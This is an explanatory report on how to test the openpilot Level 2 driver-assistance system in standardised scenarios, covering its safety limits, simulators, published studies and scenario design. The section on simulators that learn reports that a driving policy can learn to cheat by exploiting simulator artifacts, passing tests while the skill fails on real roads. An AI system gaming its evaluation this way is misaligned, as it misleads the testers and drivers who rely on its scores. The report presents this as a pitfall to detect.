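# Testing Open-Source Level 2 Driving Systems Such as openpilot in Standardised Scenarios

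## What Level 2 driver assistance is, and what openpilot does

openpilot is open-source software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car while a human driver supervises. The American company comma.ai, which George Hotz founded in 2015, develops it and sells the device it runs on, a small computer with cameras that owners fix to the windscreen of a car they already have. Hotz first planned to sell a finished driving product, and cancelled it in 2016 after the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), demanded information about its safety. comma.ai published the code a month later. Anyone can now read the software, change it, and run it against a simulator on a desktop computer, which makes openpilot unusually easy for outsiders to test.

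A scenario test puts a car, or a simulated copy of one, into a short traffic situation with set speeds and distances. Testers record how close it comes to hitting something or leaving its lane. The ego vehicle is the car driven by the system under test, and the lead vehicle is directly ahead of it in the same lane. In a cut-in, a vehicle from a neighbouring lane moves into the space ahead of the ego vehicle. In a cut-out, the lead vehicle leaves the lane and reveals whatever is ahead of it, which may be a stopped car.

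### Level 2 and its neighbours

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 by how car and driver divide the driving. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and the driver controls the other. At Level 2 the car controls both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, counts "detecting hazards and automation failures" among the driver's duties in such a car. At Level 3 the car also watches the road under stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over.

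A test of a Level 2 car involves four functions. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows to keep a distance from the lead vehicle. Automated lane centering (ALC) steers to keep the car in its lane. Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to brake, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard by itself when a collision is imminent. comma.ai's *openpilot Documentation* lists ACC, ALC, FCW and a lane departure warning as openpilot's functions. AEB is not on the list because the car provides it. On Teslas, the factory AEB stays active while openpilot drives, according to comma.ai's release post *openpilot 0.9.9*. Testers need to check whether it also stays active on each other car they test, because a run that ends in a hard stop by the factory AEB is a result for the carmaker's system.

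If a Level 3 car driving itself within its stated conditions hits a stopped van, the system has failed, because nobody else had a duty to watch the road. In a Level 2 car the driver was also responsible for seeing the van, so a system that sounded a chime and switched off four seconds before the impact may have worked as its makers intended. Whether that run is a pass depends on whether four seconds is long enough for drivers to take over, which can't be determined from the software. Counting collisions would also favour a system that switched off at every difficulty, which would never crash while engaged but would be useless. Testers therefore have to decide in advance how to score a handover, and to measure what happens well before a collision, such as how hard the car braked and how far the time-to-collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell.

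### From camera to brakes

The current device, the comma four, costs $999 and connects to the car's internal network through a wiring harness. It reads the car's speed, steering and cruise state, and sends commands to the controllers that the carmaker installed for its own assistance features. According to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), openpilot controls both steering and speed on some models, while on others it only centres the car in its lane and the factory ACC handles following and braking. Both arrangements are Level 2, but on a steering-only car, a scenario in which the lead vehicle brakes tests the carmaker's ACC and reveals almost nothing about openpilot.

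comma.ai's compatibility list, *Supported Cars*, has a column for who runs the ACC. It also gives minimum speeds. On a 2016–18 Acura ILX, openpilot will not accelerate below 26 mph or centre the car below 25 mph, so a stop-and-go scenario makes no sense there.

openpilot's driving starts with a neural network that takes in video from a narrow and a wide road-facing camera. In version 0.11, described in comma.ai's release post *openpilot 0.11*, one part of the network processes the images, and a small second part, the driving policy, uses the last two seconds at five frames per second to output steering and acceleration. The image network also estimates lane lines, road edges and the position of the lead vehicle. Most of these estimates only feed the display, but the lead-vehicle estimate serves as a fallback for the policy.

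A planner sits between the network and the car, and its behaviour depends on the driving mode. In Experimental mode, the network's own plan sets the speed. In Chill mode, openpilot follows a more conventional ACC policy, holding the speed the driver chose and slowing down for a lead vehicle. Control code then turns the plan into steering and acceleration commands.

Cars differ in how closely they follow those commands. In 2026 comma.ai added a scripted steering check in which openpilot commands small sideways accelerations on a straight, level road at 20 and 30 mph, three times each, and logs the response. A Tesla Model Y tracked the command closely, but a Kia EV6 could not turn its steering fast enough to keep up. The same software would therefore get different results in a curve scenario on those two cars.

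### The safety code and its limits

Commands reach the car only through a separate microcontroller, which comma.ai calls the panda. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a comma.ai blog post, explains its logic. The panda keeps a variable named "controls_allowed", which turns on when cruise control is switched on and off when it is cancelled. Pressing the brake pedal must always turn the variable off immediately. The panda passes no control messages to the car while the variable is off, and it blocks commands outside fixed limits even when the variable is on. None of this depends on the neural network, so a bad model cannot make the car steer more strongly than the panda permits.

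comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* lists two requirements for openpilot's design. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by stepping on the brake or pressing cancel, and the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely. comma.ai also describes driver attention, which openpilot's driver monitoring supports, as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

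Both requirements restrict what openpilot may do, but neither obliges it to act. comma.ai writes in the blog post that "in a level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option." If openpilot drives steadily into a stationary car while the driver's brake pedal works normally, it has met both requirements. A version that handles lead vehicles badly can therefore pass all of comma.ai's safety tests, but scenario tests would reveal the problem.

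comma.ai refers to international standards for the size of the limits, ISO 15622 for ACC and ISO 11270 for lane keeping. *Safety* does not give the acceleration figures, but in openpilot's source code they are about +2 m/s² for speeding up and −3.5 m/s² for braking, the values ISO 15622 also allows at motorway speeds. These limits apply where openpilot controls the speed; a factory ACC has its own.

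Braking at 3.5 m/s², openpilot's limit, is firm but well short of an emergency stop, which can reach roughly 8 m/s² on a dry road. The stopping distance from speed *v* at constant deceleration *a* is *v*²/2*a*, so from 30 m/s (108 km/h) a car needs about 129 m at openpilot's limit and about 56 m at full braking. If the ego vehicle is 45 m behind a lead vehicle, both at 30 m/s, and the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops, the ego vehicle hits it at about 14 m/s (50 km/h), even if openpilot brakes at its limit from the same instant. Openpilot would need a gap of about 72 m to stop in time, so at 45 m only the driver or the factory AEB can prevent the collision.

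The argument for capping braking at 3.5 m/s² is that openpilot sometimes brakes unnecessarily, as comma.ai admits, and a false stop at that rate gives the driver and anyone behind more time to react than one at 8 m/s². The cap also means that openpilot cannot prevent some crashes, however accurately it detects hazards.

This cap lets the tester sort failures by required deceleration, the constant braking from the moment the hazard became visible that would just avoid the collision. If it is above 3.5 m/s², a collision was certain and the run only confirms the cap. If it is 2 m/s² and the car still hits, openpilot detected the hazard late, misjudged it or planned badly.

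According to comma.ai, maximum steering under its limit moves the car 1 m sideways in 0.9 seconds, which is about 2.5 m/s² if the acceleration is constant. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.7 m lane, has about 0.95 m on each side, so in the worst case a driver has a little under a second before the wheels reach the line. The exact limits depend on the car and openpilot version. In version 0.9.9, comma.ai rebuilt the steering check for cars controlled by steering angle, starting with Tesla, so that the maximum sideways acceleration and its rate of change stay the same at all speeds.

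### What comma.ai expects to go wrong

comma.ai publishes a long list of conditions that can defeat openpilot, in *Limitations*. Much of it is what one would expect of any camera system (snow, glare, worn lane markings). Several entries, though, are predictions that a scenario test can check directly:

- **Abrupt braking.** openpilot may not stop in time behind a vehicle that stops quickly. The calculation above shows why, and roughly where the trouble should begin.
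- **Close cut-ins.** comma.ai lists these, and separately lists vehicles that are only partly in the lane. Every cut-in begins with a vehicle partly in the lane, so a tester should expect a late reaction.
- **Stationary vehicles.** These appear twice, once as vehicles in the lane that are not moving and once as whatever a cut-out reveals. comma.ai adds that ALC may not steer around them.
- **Curves.** ACC may miss a vehicle in its own lane and accelerate to the set speed. This is the nastiest item, since the car would be speeding up towards the vehicle it has missed. In sharp curves the cap on steering torque may also stop openpilot from holding the lane.

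The list gives no speeds, distances or failure rates, and it describes nearly everything as something that "may" happen, so one clean run past a stopped car does not refute it. A test can add the closing speed at which the braking comes too late, and the number of runs in which this happens out of the total.

comma.ai gives a single list for ACC and FCW together. If openpilot fails to detect a vehicle, the driver is likely to lose the braking and the warning at once, so FCW is a weak backup for openpilot's own blind spots. A factory AEB that relies on the car's own sensors is a better one.

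NHTSA is now investigating real crashes of the kind described in the stationary-vehicle entry. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported that the agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 21 September 2026, covering five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles in the car's own lane. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". This is not a finding of fault, since, as 汽车商业评论 points out, a device that was powered on was not necessarily driving. Other systems share the weakness. The NTSB has investigated two 2024 crashes in which Fords with partial automation hit stationary vehicles on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

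### Releases, users and forks

comma.ai released openpilot 0.11.0, the first version in the current series, on 17 March 2026. Version 0.11.1 followed and mainly changed driver monitoring and the device's heat tolerance. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) reports more than 30,000 drivers in the United States and over 325 supported models from 27 brands. About 5,000 of the then-current devices were in use at the start of 2023.

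The driving model changed substantially between openpilot 0.9 and 0.11. Since 2021 comma.ai has trained its models end to end, which means the network learns to drive from images without hand-coded features such as lane lines. For years it trained them in a simulator that altered recorded video to show the road from a slightly different position. The simulator could only imitate small changes of speed, and comma.ai acknowledges that the resulting models did not reliably settle at a sensible speed on the highway. In version 0.10, released in 2025, a "world model" (a large network that predicts the next video frames from past frames and the car's action) took over the planning part of training. In 0.11 it also generates the video.

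comma.ai reports that the 0.11 model picks its speed better and reacts noticeably better around parked cars. Its published support is its own simulations and the fact that users of the test builds now choose Experimental mode more often than the ACC policy, which is evidence that people like it and only weak evidence about stopped vehicles.

Chill mode has also changed. The network can now hold back acceleration in that mode, according to comma.ai's notes for the March 2025 release, *github commaai/openpilot v0.9.8*. A 2025 study ran version 0.9.7, which predates these changes, through six scenarios without injected faults, so its results could understate or overstate how well the software people drive with today performs.

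Many owners run a fork, a modified copy of openpilot such as sunnypilot or FrogPilot. Forks are free to change the driving model, the tuning and the planner, but comma.ai asks them not to weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. Any fork that edits the safety code must give up the openpilot name and still pass the full set of safety tests. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) identifies FrogPilot as the software on a Toyota RAV4 that hit a parked police car in Louisiana in February 2026, killing two passengers.

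## Setting up a test: software version, driving mode, simulator or car

A scenario result applies to one exact build of openpilot, in one driving mode, on one real or simulated car. Changing any of these can change the outcome of the same cut-in, so a tester has to choose and record all three before designing scenarios.

### The software version

A version number may not identify the software, because many owners run forks, which are modified copies of openpilot. IT之家 reports that, according to NHTSA, some of the five crashes under investigation may have involved forks, including at least one of the fatal crashes. It is safer to record the commit, the identifier that the version-control system Git gives to one exact state of the code. It also helps to record the name of the driving model, since a fork can replace the model and leave the rest unchanged.

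Researchers usually test versions of openpilot that most drivers no longer use. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses openpilot 0.9.7, the latest stable release at the time of the experiments, but version 0.9.8 had been out for a month when the paper appeared in April 2025. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (Beck, Huff and Chakraborty, 2024) uses a modified 0.8.13. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the longest gap between software release and publication, since it uses 0.8.9, released in 2021. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the exception, because the researchers ran a recent production model, which comma.ai calls Cinque,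 inside their own control code.

| Study | Published | What it ran | Later changes by comma.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | May 2024 | 0.8.13, modified | Experimental mode (0.9.0) |
| Chen and colleagues | April 2025 | 0.9.7 | Network can hold back acceleration in Chill mode (0.9.8); new training method (0.10) |
| Zhao and colleagues | April 2026 | 0.8.9 | Repaired lead-vehicle training (0.8.10); Experimental mode (0.9.0) |
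| Gao and colleagues | November 2026 | Cinque driving model | |
| *Current release* | 23 October 2026 | 0.11.2 | |

The notes for the release directly after 0.8.9, *commaai/openpilot v0.8.10*, record a fix to the training on lead vehicles that made the predictions "significantly more accurate". Anyone who used 0.8.9 to judge how openpilot follows cars today would be judging a fault that comma.ai repaired years ago. This problem mostly does not affect Zhao and colleagues' results, because they injected memory errors and compared the corrupted network with a clean copy of the same version.

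### The driving mode

Version 0.9.0 introduced Experimental mode. According to comma.ai's release post, *openpilot 0.9.0*, the car in this mode drives at the speed the model predicts a human would choose, including slowing for turns and stopping at traffic lights. Studies of 0.8 versions could only test the conventional ACC logic that Chill mode still uses.

The driving mode affects how a tester can diagnose a failure. In Chill mode, the network estimates the distance and speed of the lead vehicle, and a separate policy works out the braking. If the car stops late, a tester can compare the estimates with the true values to find out whether the network or the policy was at fault. In Experimental mode, the network produces the speed plan, so the car may fail to brake even when the lead estimate is accurate.

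The label "Experimental mode" has covered two designs. Up to version 0.9, the network predicted the path of a human driver, and an optimiser (model predictive control, or MPC) calculated how to get the car onto it. comma.ai's release post *openpilot 0.10* reports that the company removed the optimiser from Experimental mode but kept the classical policy for lead vehicles in Chill mode. comma.ai plans to move the network's speed control into Chill mode in version 1.0, which would change what a result labelled "Chill" means.

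In Experimental mode, the driver's set speed is only an upper limit, so a scenario that calls for 50 mph may begin with the ego vehicle doing 43, which makes a slow lead vehicle easier to handle. The tester should log the speed when the scenario starts and reject the run if it is wrong.

### The factory brakes and the safety code

Two other systems can change the commands or add braking of their own, and a simulator contains neither of them unless somebody builds them.

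Some cars disable automatic emergency braking (AEB) when openpilot is engaged, and others leave it on. The AEB may use its own sensors or share data with the driver assistance. Chen and colleagues therefore simulated three arrangements: no AEB, an AEB fed with the same corrupted data as openpilot, and an AEB with an independent data source. Their AEB applies 90% braking when the time-to-collision falls below the ego vehicle's speed in m/s divided by 3.8, 95% below the speed divided by 5.8, and full braking below the speed divided by 9.8.

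This AEB brakes early. At 50 mph (22.4 m/s) the first threshold is 5.9 seconds, so the formula calls for 90% braking 131 m from a stationary car. At that distance, steady braking at 1.9 m/s² would be enough to stop in time, well within openpilot's own limit of 3.5 m/s². With such an AEB on, a test would rarely show whether openpilot could handle a stopped car on its own. To evaluate openpilot itself, a tester should run the scenario with AEB off, because runs with AEB on test the safety of the whole car.

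The other system is the safety code, which runs on the panda on the road but does not run in the simulation. Chen and colleagues copied its logic into a software check with the same acceleration and braking limits. Without such a check, a simulated openpilot could brake harder than a real one and avoid collisions that would happen on the road. A rebuilt check can differ from the original, which changes between versions and cars. Testers can look for differences by sending both the same commands and comparing which ones each blocks.

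### Choosing a platform

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) separates model-level testing, which checks a network's predictions on their own, from system-level testing, which checks how the whole car behaves as a result of those predictions. Most test platforms are more realistic than a short calculation but less realistic than a real car on a closed track.

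A planner-only test needs the fewest resources. The test program simulates a lead vehicle, gives the planner that vehicle's exact distance and speed, receives an acceleration *a*, and moves both cars forward by a fraction of a second. With time step Δ*t*, the ego speed *v* becomes *v* + *a*Δ*t*, and the gap changes by (*v*_lead − *v*)Δ*t*. openpilot's repository contains tests of this kind, and thousands of them can run in minutes. They show whether the ACC policy would stop the car given perfect information. They contain no images, so they cannot test detection or the speed that the network chooses in Experimental mode.

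Tests that use camera images need a simulator that renders them. MetaDrive is lightweight, generates its own road maps and runs at up to 1,500 frames per second on a standard PC, according to its documentation. comma.ai now uses it for openpilot. CARLA needs more computing power but looks more realistic. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its photorealistic towns and highways, with changing weather and a day–night cycle. This makes CARLA the natural choice for testing glare or rain. MetaDrive has no direct way to change the weather or the light, so Chen and colleagues could only lower the friction of the road.

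Both simulators also model the car, whereas vehicle-in-the-loop testing places a real car in a simulated environment. Beck and colleagues put a 2019 Toyota RAV4 on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. CARLA simulated the road, openpilot drove, and the car's real brakes and steering responded. A device linked the front and rear axles because the car's safety systems would have reported a fault if only two wheels had turned. To protect the equipment, the team stayed below 40 mph, which rules out most motorway scenarios.

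| Platform | Can test | Cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Planner only, simulated lead | Braking logic in Chill mode, over thousands of cases | Detection, steering, Experimental mode |
| MetaDrive | The full software loop, curves, lead vehicles, road friction | Weather and lighting, real brakes |
| CARLA | The full software loop, weather, night, glare | Real brakes and steering |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real brakes and steering with dangerous virtual traffic | High speeds, real camera images, tyre grip |
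| Test track | The complete car with real light and real cameras | Large numbers of runs, exact repetition |

No platform in the table covers both detection and braking realistically at scale, so a careful tester would use two. Beck and colleagues' stopping tests give a strong reason to include a real car, because software-only runs showed almost none of the near-collisions that the RAV4 produced on the rollers. They also tried a cheaper combination. They recorded the car's path on the rollers once, then moved a virtual camera along that fixed path in different weather and logged only the network's errors. This replay needs no car and can run faster than real time. The errors predicted well how close the real car had come to a collision in the same weather.

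### How a simulator drives openpilot

openpilot expects cameras and a car. A program called the bridge supplies both. comma.ai's instructions, *openpilot in simulator*, originally described three processes: the CARLA simulator, openpilot and the bridge between them. A later copy of *openpilot in simulator* adds MetaDrive as an alternative. One cycle works like this:

1. The simulator renders what the road camera would capture, and the bridge hands the frame to openpilot.
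2. The bridge invents the messages that a real car would send over its internal network, such as speed and steering angle. Without them openpilot does not engage.
3. The driving network processes the frame, and the planner and control code produce steering and acceleration commands.
4. The bridge translates the commands into throttle, brake and steering for the simulated car.
5. The physics engine moves every vehicle forward by 10 ms, and the cycle starts again from the new position.

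This is a closed-loop test, because each command changes the next camera image. The simulation runs 100 physics steps a second and openpilot's driving model runs 20 times a second, so there are five physics steps for every frame. At 50 mph the car covers 22 cm per step and 1.1 m per frame. Chen and colleagues ran each simulation for 10,000 steps, or 100 seconds, and Zhao and colleagues ran each for 6,000 steps.

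Vehicle-in-the-loop testing replaces steps 4 and 5 with measurements. Beck and colleagues used a simple geometric model to calculate the virtual car's position from the RAV4's wheel speeds and steering angle. In each 10 ms step, the car moves *v*Δ*t* along its heading, and the heading turns by about *v*Δ*t*·tan(*δ*)/*L*, where *δ* is the angle of the front wheels and *L* is the wheelbase (2.69 m). Turning the RAV4's steering wheel by 14.3° turns the front wheels by 1°, so at 30 mph the virtual car's heading changes by about 5° per second.

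### Where the connection goes wrong

comma.ai trains the network on video from real roads, and a simulator's images differ from that video in ways that are hard to predict. When Chen and colleagues changed MetaDrive's lighting with outside rendering software, openpilot drove worse even in normal conditions, and they dropped the experiment. In *ScenarioNet*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) ran openpilot on real traffic recordings rebuilt in MetaDrive, and they warn that their 3D models, collected from the internet, may produce unrealistic images. Before running any scenarios, a tester can measure the problem as Beck and colleagues did, by dividing the network's estimate of the distance to the lead vehicle by the true distance, which the simulator supplies. If this ratio is far from 1 in clear weather behind an ordinary car, the simulator may be the cause, and later collisions will be hard to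 interpret.

A real RAV4 has a radar that openpilot can use, but Beck and colleagues disabled it and relied on camera images alone. Their results therefore apply better to cars without usable radar than to the RAV4 as owners drive it. Current driving models take in both a narrow and a wide view, but in the later bridge a tester has to switch on the second camera.

comma.ai warns that the CARLA simulator needs an NVIDIA graphics card and may not run smoothly, so the bridge uses low image quality by default. If frames arrive late, the car moves further between them than the network is designed for. Software versions can also be incompatible. Chen and colleagues could not use CARLA because it needed a different Python environment from openpilot 0.9.7. Zhao and colleagues paired openpilot 0.8.9 with CARLA 0.9.11. Laboratories have little reason to change a pair that works, which probably explains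 some of the delay in the first table.

In their software-only runs, Beck and colleagues gave the CARLA vehicle the RAV4's weight and steering ratio but kept the 2.89 m wheelbase of a Tesla Model Y, to stay compatible with openpilot's simulator tool. With this longer wheelbase, the car turns about 7% less than the RAV4 for the same steering angle. The simulated vehicle also reacted more sharply to commands than the real one.

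The code that turns a driving model's plan into vehicle controls can change its test score. Gao and colleagues ran the unchanged openpilot model through 433 scenes that a neural network had reconstructed from real drives. The model scored 0.245 out of 1 when its raw plan went to the simulator's controller. With their own layer of code, which set the speed using openpilot's lead-vehicle logic, the same weights scored 0.377. Poorer code from the tester could therefore have made the score about a third lower, and readers could not have told this from the result.

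Even 0.377 is a low score. Gao and colleagues attribute much of it to the unfamiliar simulator, where every planner that had not been trained in it failed at least half the scenes. But failed scenes fell from 247 to 91 when they gave the model a route to follow and trained it further on recorded human driving, without using the simulator or changing the part that processes images. The simulator's images therefore can't have been the main obstacle. The results also suggest that the task itself was a problem, because openpilot had to follow routes through junctions, which it does not do as a Level 2 system.

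On a second simulator in the same study, openpilot had the best collision and time-to-collision scores of the seven models tested, but completed only 22% of the route on average. It often stalled, and a stationary car is unlikely to hit anything, so any platform test needs to measure progress as well as safety.

### comma.ai's own driving test

comma.ai has had an automatic driving test in MetaDrive since version 0.9.8. It belongs to the company's continuous integration, the checks that run on each proposed change to the code. It starts the whole of openpilot, from the driving network to the messages for the car, and requires it to drive a fixed track. Before that, the automatic check of the model only compared its outputs with stored reference values and gave no information about driving.

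The specification required at least a minute of driving and more than 20 passes in a row. The test also had to fail if a reasonable user would have disengaged, for example because the car left its lane. comma.ai separately limits every test in its continuous integration to one minute and has disabled the button for rerunning failures, so contributors made the length of the drive adjustable. The test is good for detecting broken software, but none of its criteria involves another vehicle, so a pass is no evidence about cut-ins or braking.

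While preparing openpilot 0.10, comma.ai built 25 scenarios in the CARLA simulator in which the ego vehicle approaches a stationary lead vehicle at various speeds, and compared how confidently the old and new networks detected the lead vehicle. The published comparison covers only detection probability, so it doesn't show whether the car would brake in time.

### Measuring the car separately

If the ego vehicle stops 2 m too late, the network may have detected the lead vehicle late, the planner may have commanded too little braking, or the car may have been slow to respond. Only the first two are faults in openpilot's decisions, and the tester can't distinguish them from the third using only a log of the distance between the cars. The tester also needs to know how the car responds to a command known in advance.

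*DrivingBench* (2026) shows that openpilot's control code can be used without its driving network. Outside AI models drove a 2022 Toyota Corolla through a comma four and a modified version of openpilot. These models, rather than openpilot's own network, sent the motion commands. openpilot's control code turned the commands into limited steering torque, while a separate loop held the requested speed.

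comma.ai's longitudinal maneuver report, also new in 0.9.8, applies this idea to speed. openpilot commands a scripted series of accelerations and logs when the car reaches each one. One published *Longitudinal maneuver report*, for a Volkswagen ID.4, begins with the software commit, the car's settings and the firmware versions of its camera and radar, which is the kind of record a scenario test should keep too. Some of its results:

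| Command | Runs that reached it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 1 m/s² from 20 mph | 3 of 3 | 0.60–1.10 s |
| Brake at 4 m/s² from 20 mph | 1 of 3 | 1.40 s |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² from 20 mph | 3 of 3 | 0.60–0.95 s |
| Accelerate at 4 m/s² from 20 mph | 0 of 3 | |
| Start from a stop | 3 of 3 | 2.25–3.55 s |

The two commands of 4 m/s² lie outside openpilot's usual limits, so it was to be expected that some runs would fall short. The gentle braking runs are more informative because the same command on the same car took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds to take effect. At 20 mph, the car travels about 4.5 m in the half second between those two delays. A simulator that applies commands instantly leaves out both the delay and its variation. The report also records the slope of the road for each run, since a hill can strengthen or weaken braking, and marks runs that did not go to plan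 as invalid.

On a Toyota, by contrast, comma.ai found that the car's own controller often braked harder than openpilot had commanded, which made stop-and-go traffic uncomfortable. comma.ai changed the Toyota control code rather than the driving model, which a tester who saw only the harsh braking might have blamed.

The lateral maneuver report in version 0.11.1 is the scripted steering check on which the Kia EV6 fell behind its commands. Each maneuver starts once the car has held its speed for two seconds, and follows one of three commanded profiles:

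- **Step right:** 0.5 m/s² to the right for 1 second, then 0.5 m/s² to the left for 1.5 seconds.
- **Step left:** the mirror image.
- **Sine:** a smooth swing that peaks at 1.0 m/s² and takes 2 seconds for a full cycle.

If the car follows the commands exactly, the steps move it no more than 0.5 m sideways and one cycle of the sine moves it about 0.64 m, so it can stay in its lane. These gentle commands reveal delays and slow steering, but a car that passes may still be unable to steer sharply enough for a tight curve at speed.

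One report per car model is not quite enough, because steering delay differs even between individual cars of the same model, as comma.ai notes in *openpilot 0.9.9*. Since version 0.10, openpilot has estimated this delay while driving and corrected for it. A tester should let the estimate settle before the first curve scenario, or the early runs will differ from the later ones for reasons unrelated to the scenario.

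### Simulators that learn, and policies that cheat

comma.ai's training in simulation creates a problem for anyone who wants to test its models there. In *openpilot 0.11* the company writes that a policy trained in a hand-coded simulator "will learn to cheat using artifacts of the simulator". If the simulator distorts the picture slightly whenever the car drifts to the left, for example, the network can learn to steer by the distortion. It will then hold its lane beautifully in the simulator, and the skill will be worthless on a road where the distortion does not exist.

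comma.ai's answer is the world model, which generates the video itself. The argument is that a policy much smaller than its simulator cannot find and memorise the simulator's flaws, and that more data and computing power will make those flaws smaller. This is plausible, but the release post offers it as a principle and does not report a test for cheating. Size may also be the wrong measure, since a small network needs only one reliable flaw.

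A learned simulator, or world model, can test large changes of speed, which the older simulator could not show. In it, comma.ai can start the car on an empty highway at different speeds and check whether it settles at a sensible one. It can also push the car 1 m sideways and watch it recover.

The generated video may not follow the driving commands, which is the weak point of this method. If the policy brakes and the video does not slow down enough, the test result is wrong. comma.ai checked for this by estimating the car's movement from the generated frames and comparing it with the commanded movement, and needed an extra sampling technique to bring the two close together. Small errors also build up as each generated frame feeds the next, and comma.ai trained the world model on simulated stretches of at most seven seconds, far shorter than the 100-second runs of Chen and colleagues. To make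 the policy tolerate imperfect cars, comma.ai also adds random delays and errors in steering, gas and brakes during training. *openpilot 0.10.3* describes a change that makes this noise start from zero, which training with the world model required.

An independent tester who uses the simulator in which a model was trained may get a result inflated by cheating, while unfamiliar images can lower the result in any other simulator. The advantage of testing in the training simulator can be large. Gao and colleagues trained their adapted openpilot in one simulator, where it then scored 0.907, against 0.331 for a rival with no previous exposure to that simulator. In a simulator new to both, the two systems scored 0.460 and 0.461, respectively.

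## Designing the scenarios: lead vehicles, cut-ins, curves and steady cruising

After choosing the software, driving mode and platform, a tester has to decide which traffic situations to run, and at which speeds and distances. The speeds and distances largely determine the result. A cut-in can be so gentle that any cruise control could handle it, or so abrupt that openpilot, which brakes at no more than about 3.5 m/s², will hit the other car however early it reacts.

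### From a crash type to a test

Scenario design usually starts from crash records. *Pre-Crash Scenario Framework for Crash Avoidance Systems Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications* (Najm, Toma and Harding) describes a pre-crash scenario as the movements of the vehicles plus the critical event immediately before the crash. NHTSA's *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research* lists 37 such scenarios, which together cover about 5.9 million police-reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles. In *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data*, Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues (2019) found that nine groups of scenarios accounted for 89% of police-reported crashes and 94% of fatal ones.

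The typology can miss software faults because it counts crashes, nearly all of which happened while a human was driving. A system that sometimes brakes hard on an empty road may cause few reported crashes, and nothing in the typology would lead a tester to look for that fault.

A crash type is too vague to run as a test. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) defines three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, a logical scenario expresses it as parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value. Only a concrete scenario can become a test case, and the tester must first specify the car's expected behaviour and the equipment for the run.

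| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Crash type | The lead vehicle slows down and the car behind hits it |
| Functional scenario | On a dry motorway, the ego vehicle follows a lead vehicle, which brakes to a stop |
| Logical scenario | Speed 15–35 m/s, gap 15–100 m, lead braking 1–8 m/s²; both cars start at the same speed |
| Concrete scenario | Speed 20 m/s, gap 35 m, lead braking 3 m/s² |
| Test case | The concrete scenario, run in a planner-only test; the ego vehicle should stop without touching the lead vehicle |

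The ranges in the table are illustrative, but the concrete scenario is one of openpilot's own planner tests. Recording them is useful even if testers run only a few concrete cases, because the ranges show how much the runs leave out. For example, a clean stop from a 35 m gap is weak evidence that the system will stop cleanly from a 15 m gap.

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) describes two additions to the basic scheme. A logical scenario can include relations between parameters, such as the condition above that both cars start at the same speed, and a probability distribution for each parameter's range. If the distributions come from real traffic, random sampling produces mostly ordinary cases and few dangerous ones. This is useful for estimating everyday performance but is a slow way to find the system's limits. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) instead takes concrete scenarios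 directly from recorded motorway traffic, guided by UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane-keeping systems.

### Six scenarios at 50 mph

Chen and colleagues tested openpilot 0.9.7 in six situations that the NHTSA typology identifies as high-risk. Their fault-free runs are the main published scenario test of that version. In all six situations, the ego vehicle cruises at 50 mph (22.4 m/s) and starts 60 m or 230 m behind the lead vehicle, on a dry highway on a bright morning.

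| Scenario | What the other vehicles do |
|---|---|
| S1 | The lead vehicle holds 30 mph |
| S2 | The lead vehicle drives at 30 mph, then accelerates to 40 mph |
| S3 | The lead vehicle drives at 40 mph, then slows to 30 mph |
| S4 | The lead vehicle drives at 30 mph, then brakes suddenly to a stop because of an obstacle |
| S5 | The lead vehicle drives at 30 mph, and another vehicle cuts in from the neighbouring lane |
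| S6 | Two lead vehicles drive at 30 mph in the same lane, and the nearer one moves to the next lane |

S1 is easy. The gap closes at 8.9 m/s, so the time-to-collision (TTC) is 6.7 seconds from 60 m and 25.7 seconds from 230 m. For a lead vehicle at constant speed, the required deceleration is the square of the speed difference divided by twice the gap, which gives 0.67 m/s² from 60 m and 0.17 m/s² from 230 m. S2 is easier still because the lead vehicle speeds up. S3 starts with half the closing speed of S1 and gets harder when the lead vehicle slows.

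The researchers chose the two gaps so that the ego vehicle would catch up with the lead vehicle on both straight and curved road. From 230 m, the ego vehicle drives about 500 m before it is within 30 m of a car doing 30 mph, by which point it has apparently reached a curve. This design needs fewer runs, but if runs from 230 m go worse than runs from 60 m, the cause could be the curve or the longer approach. Testing both gaps on both kinds of road would separate the two effects but double the number of runs.

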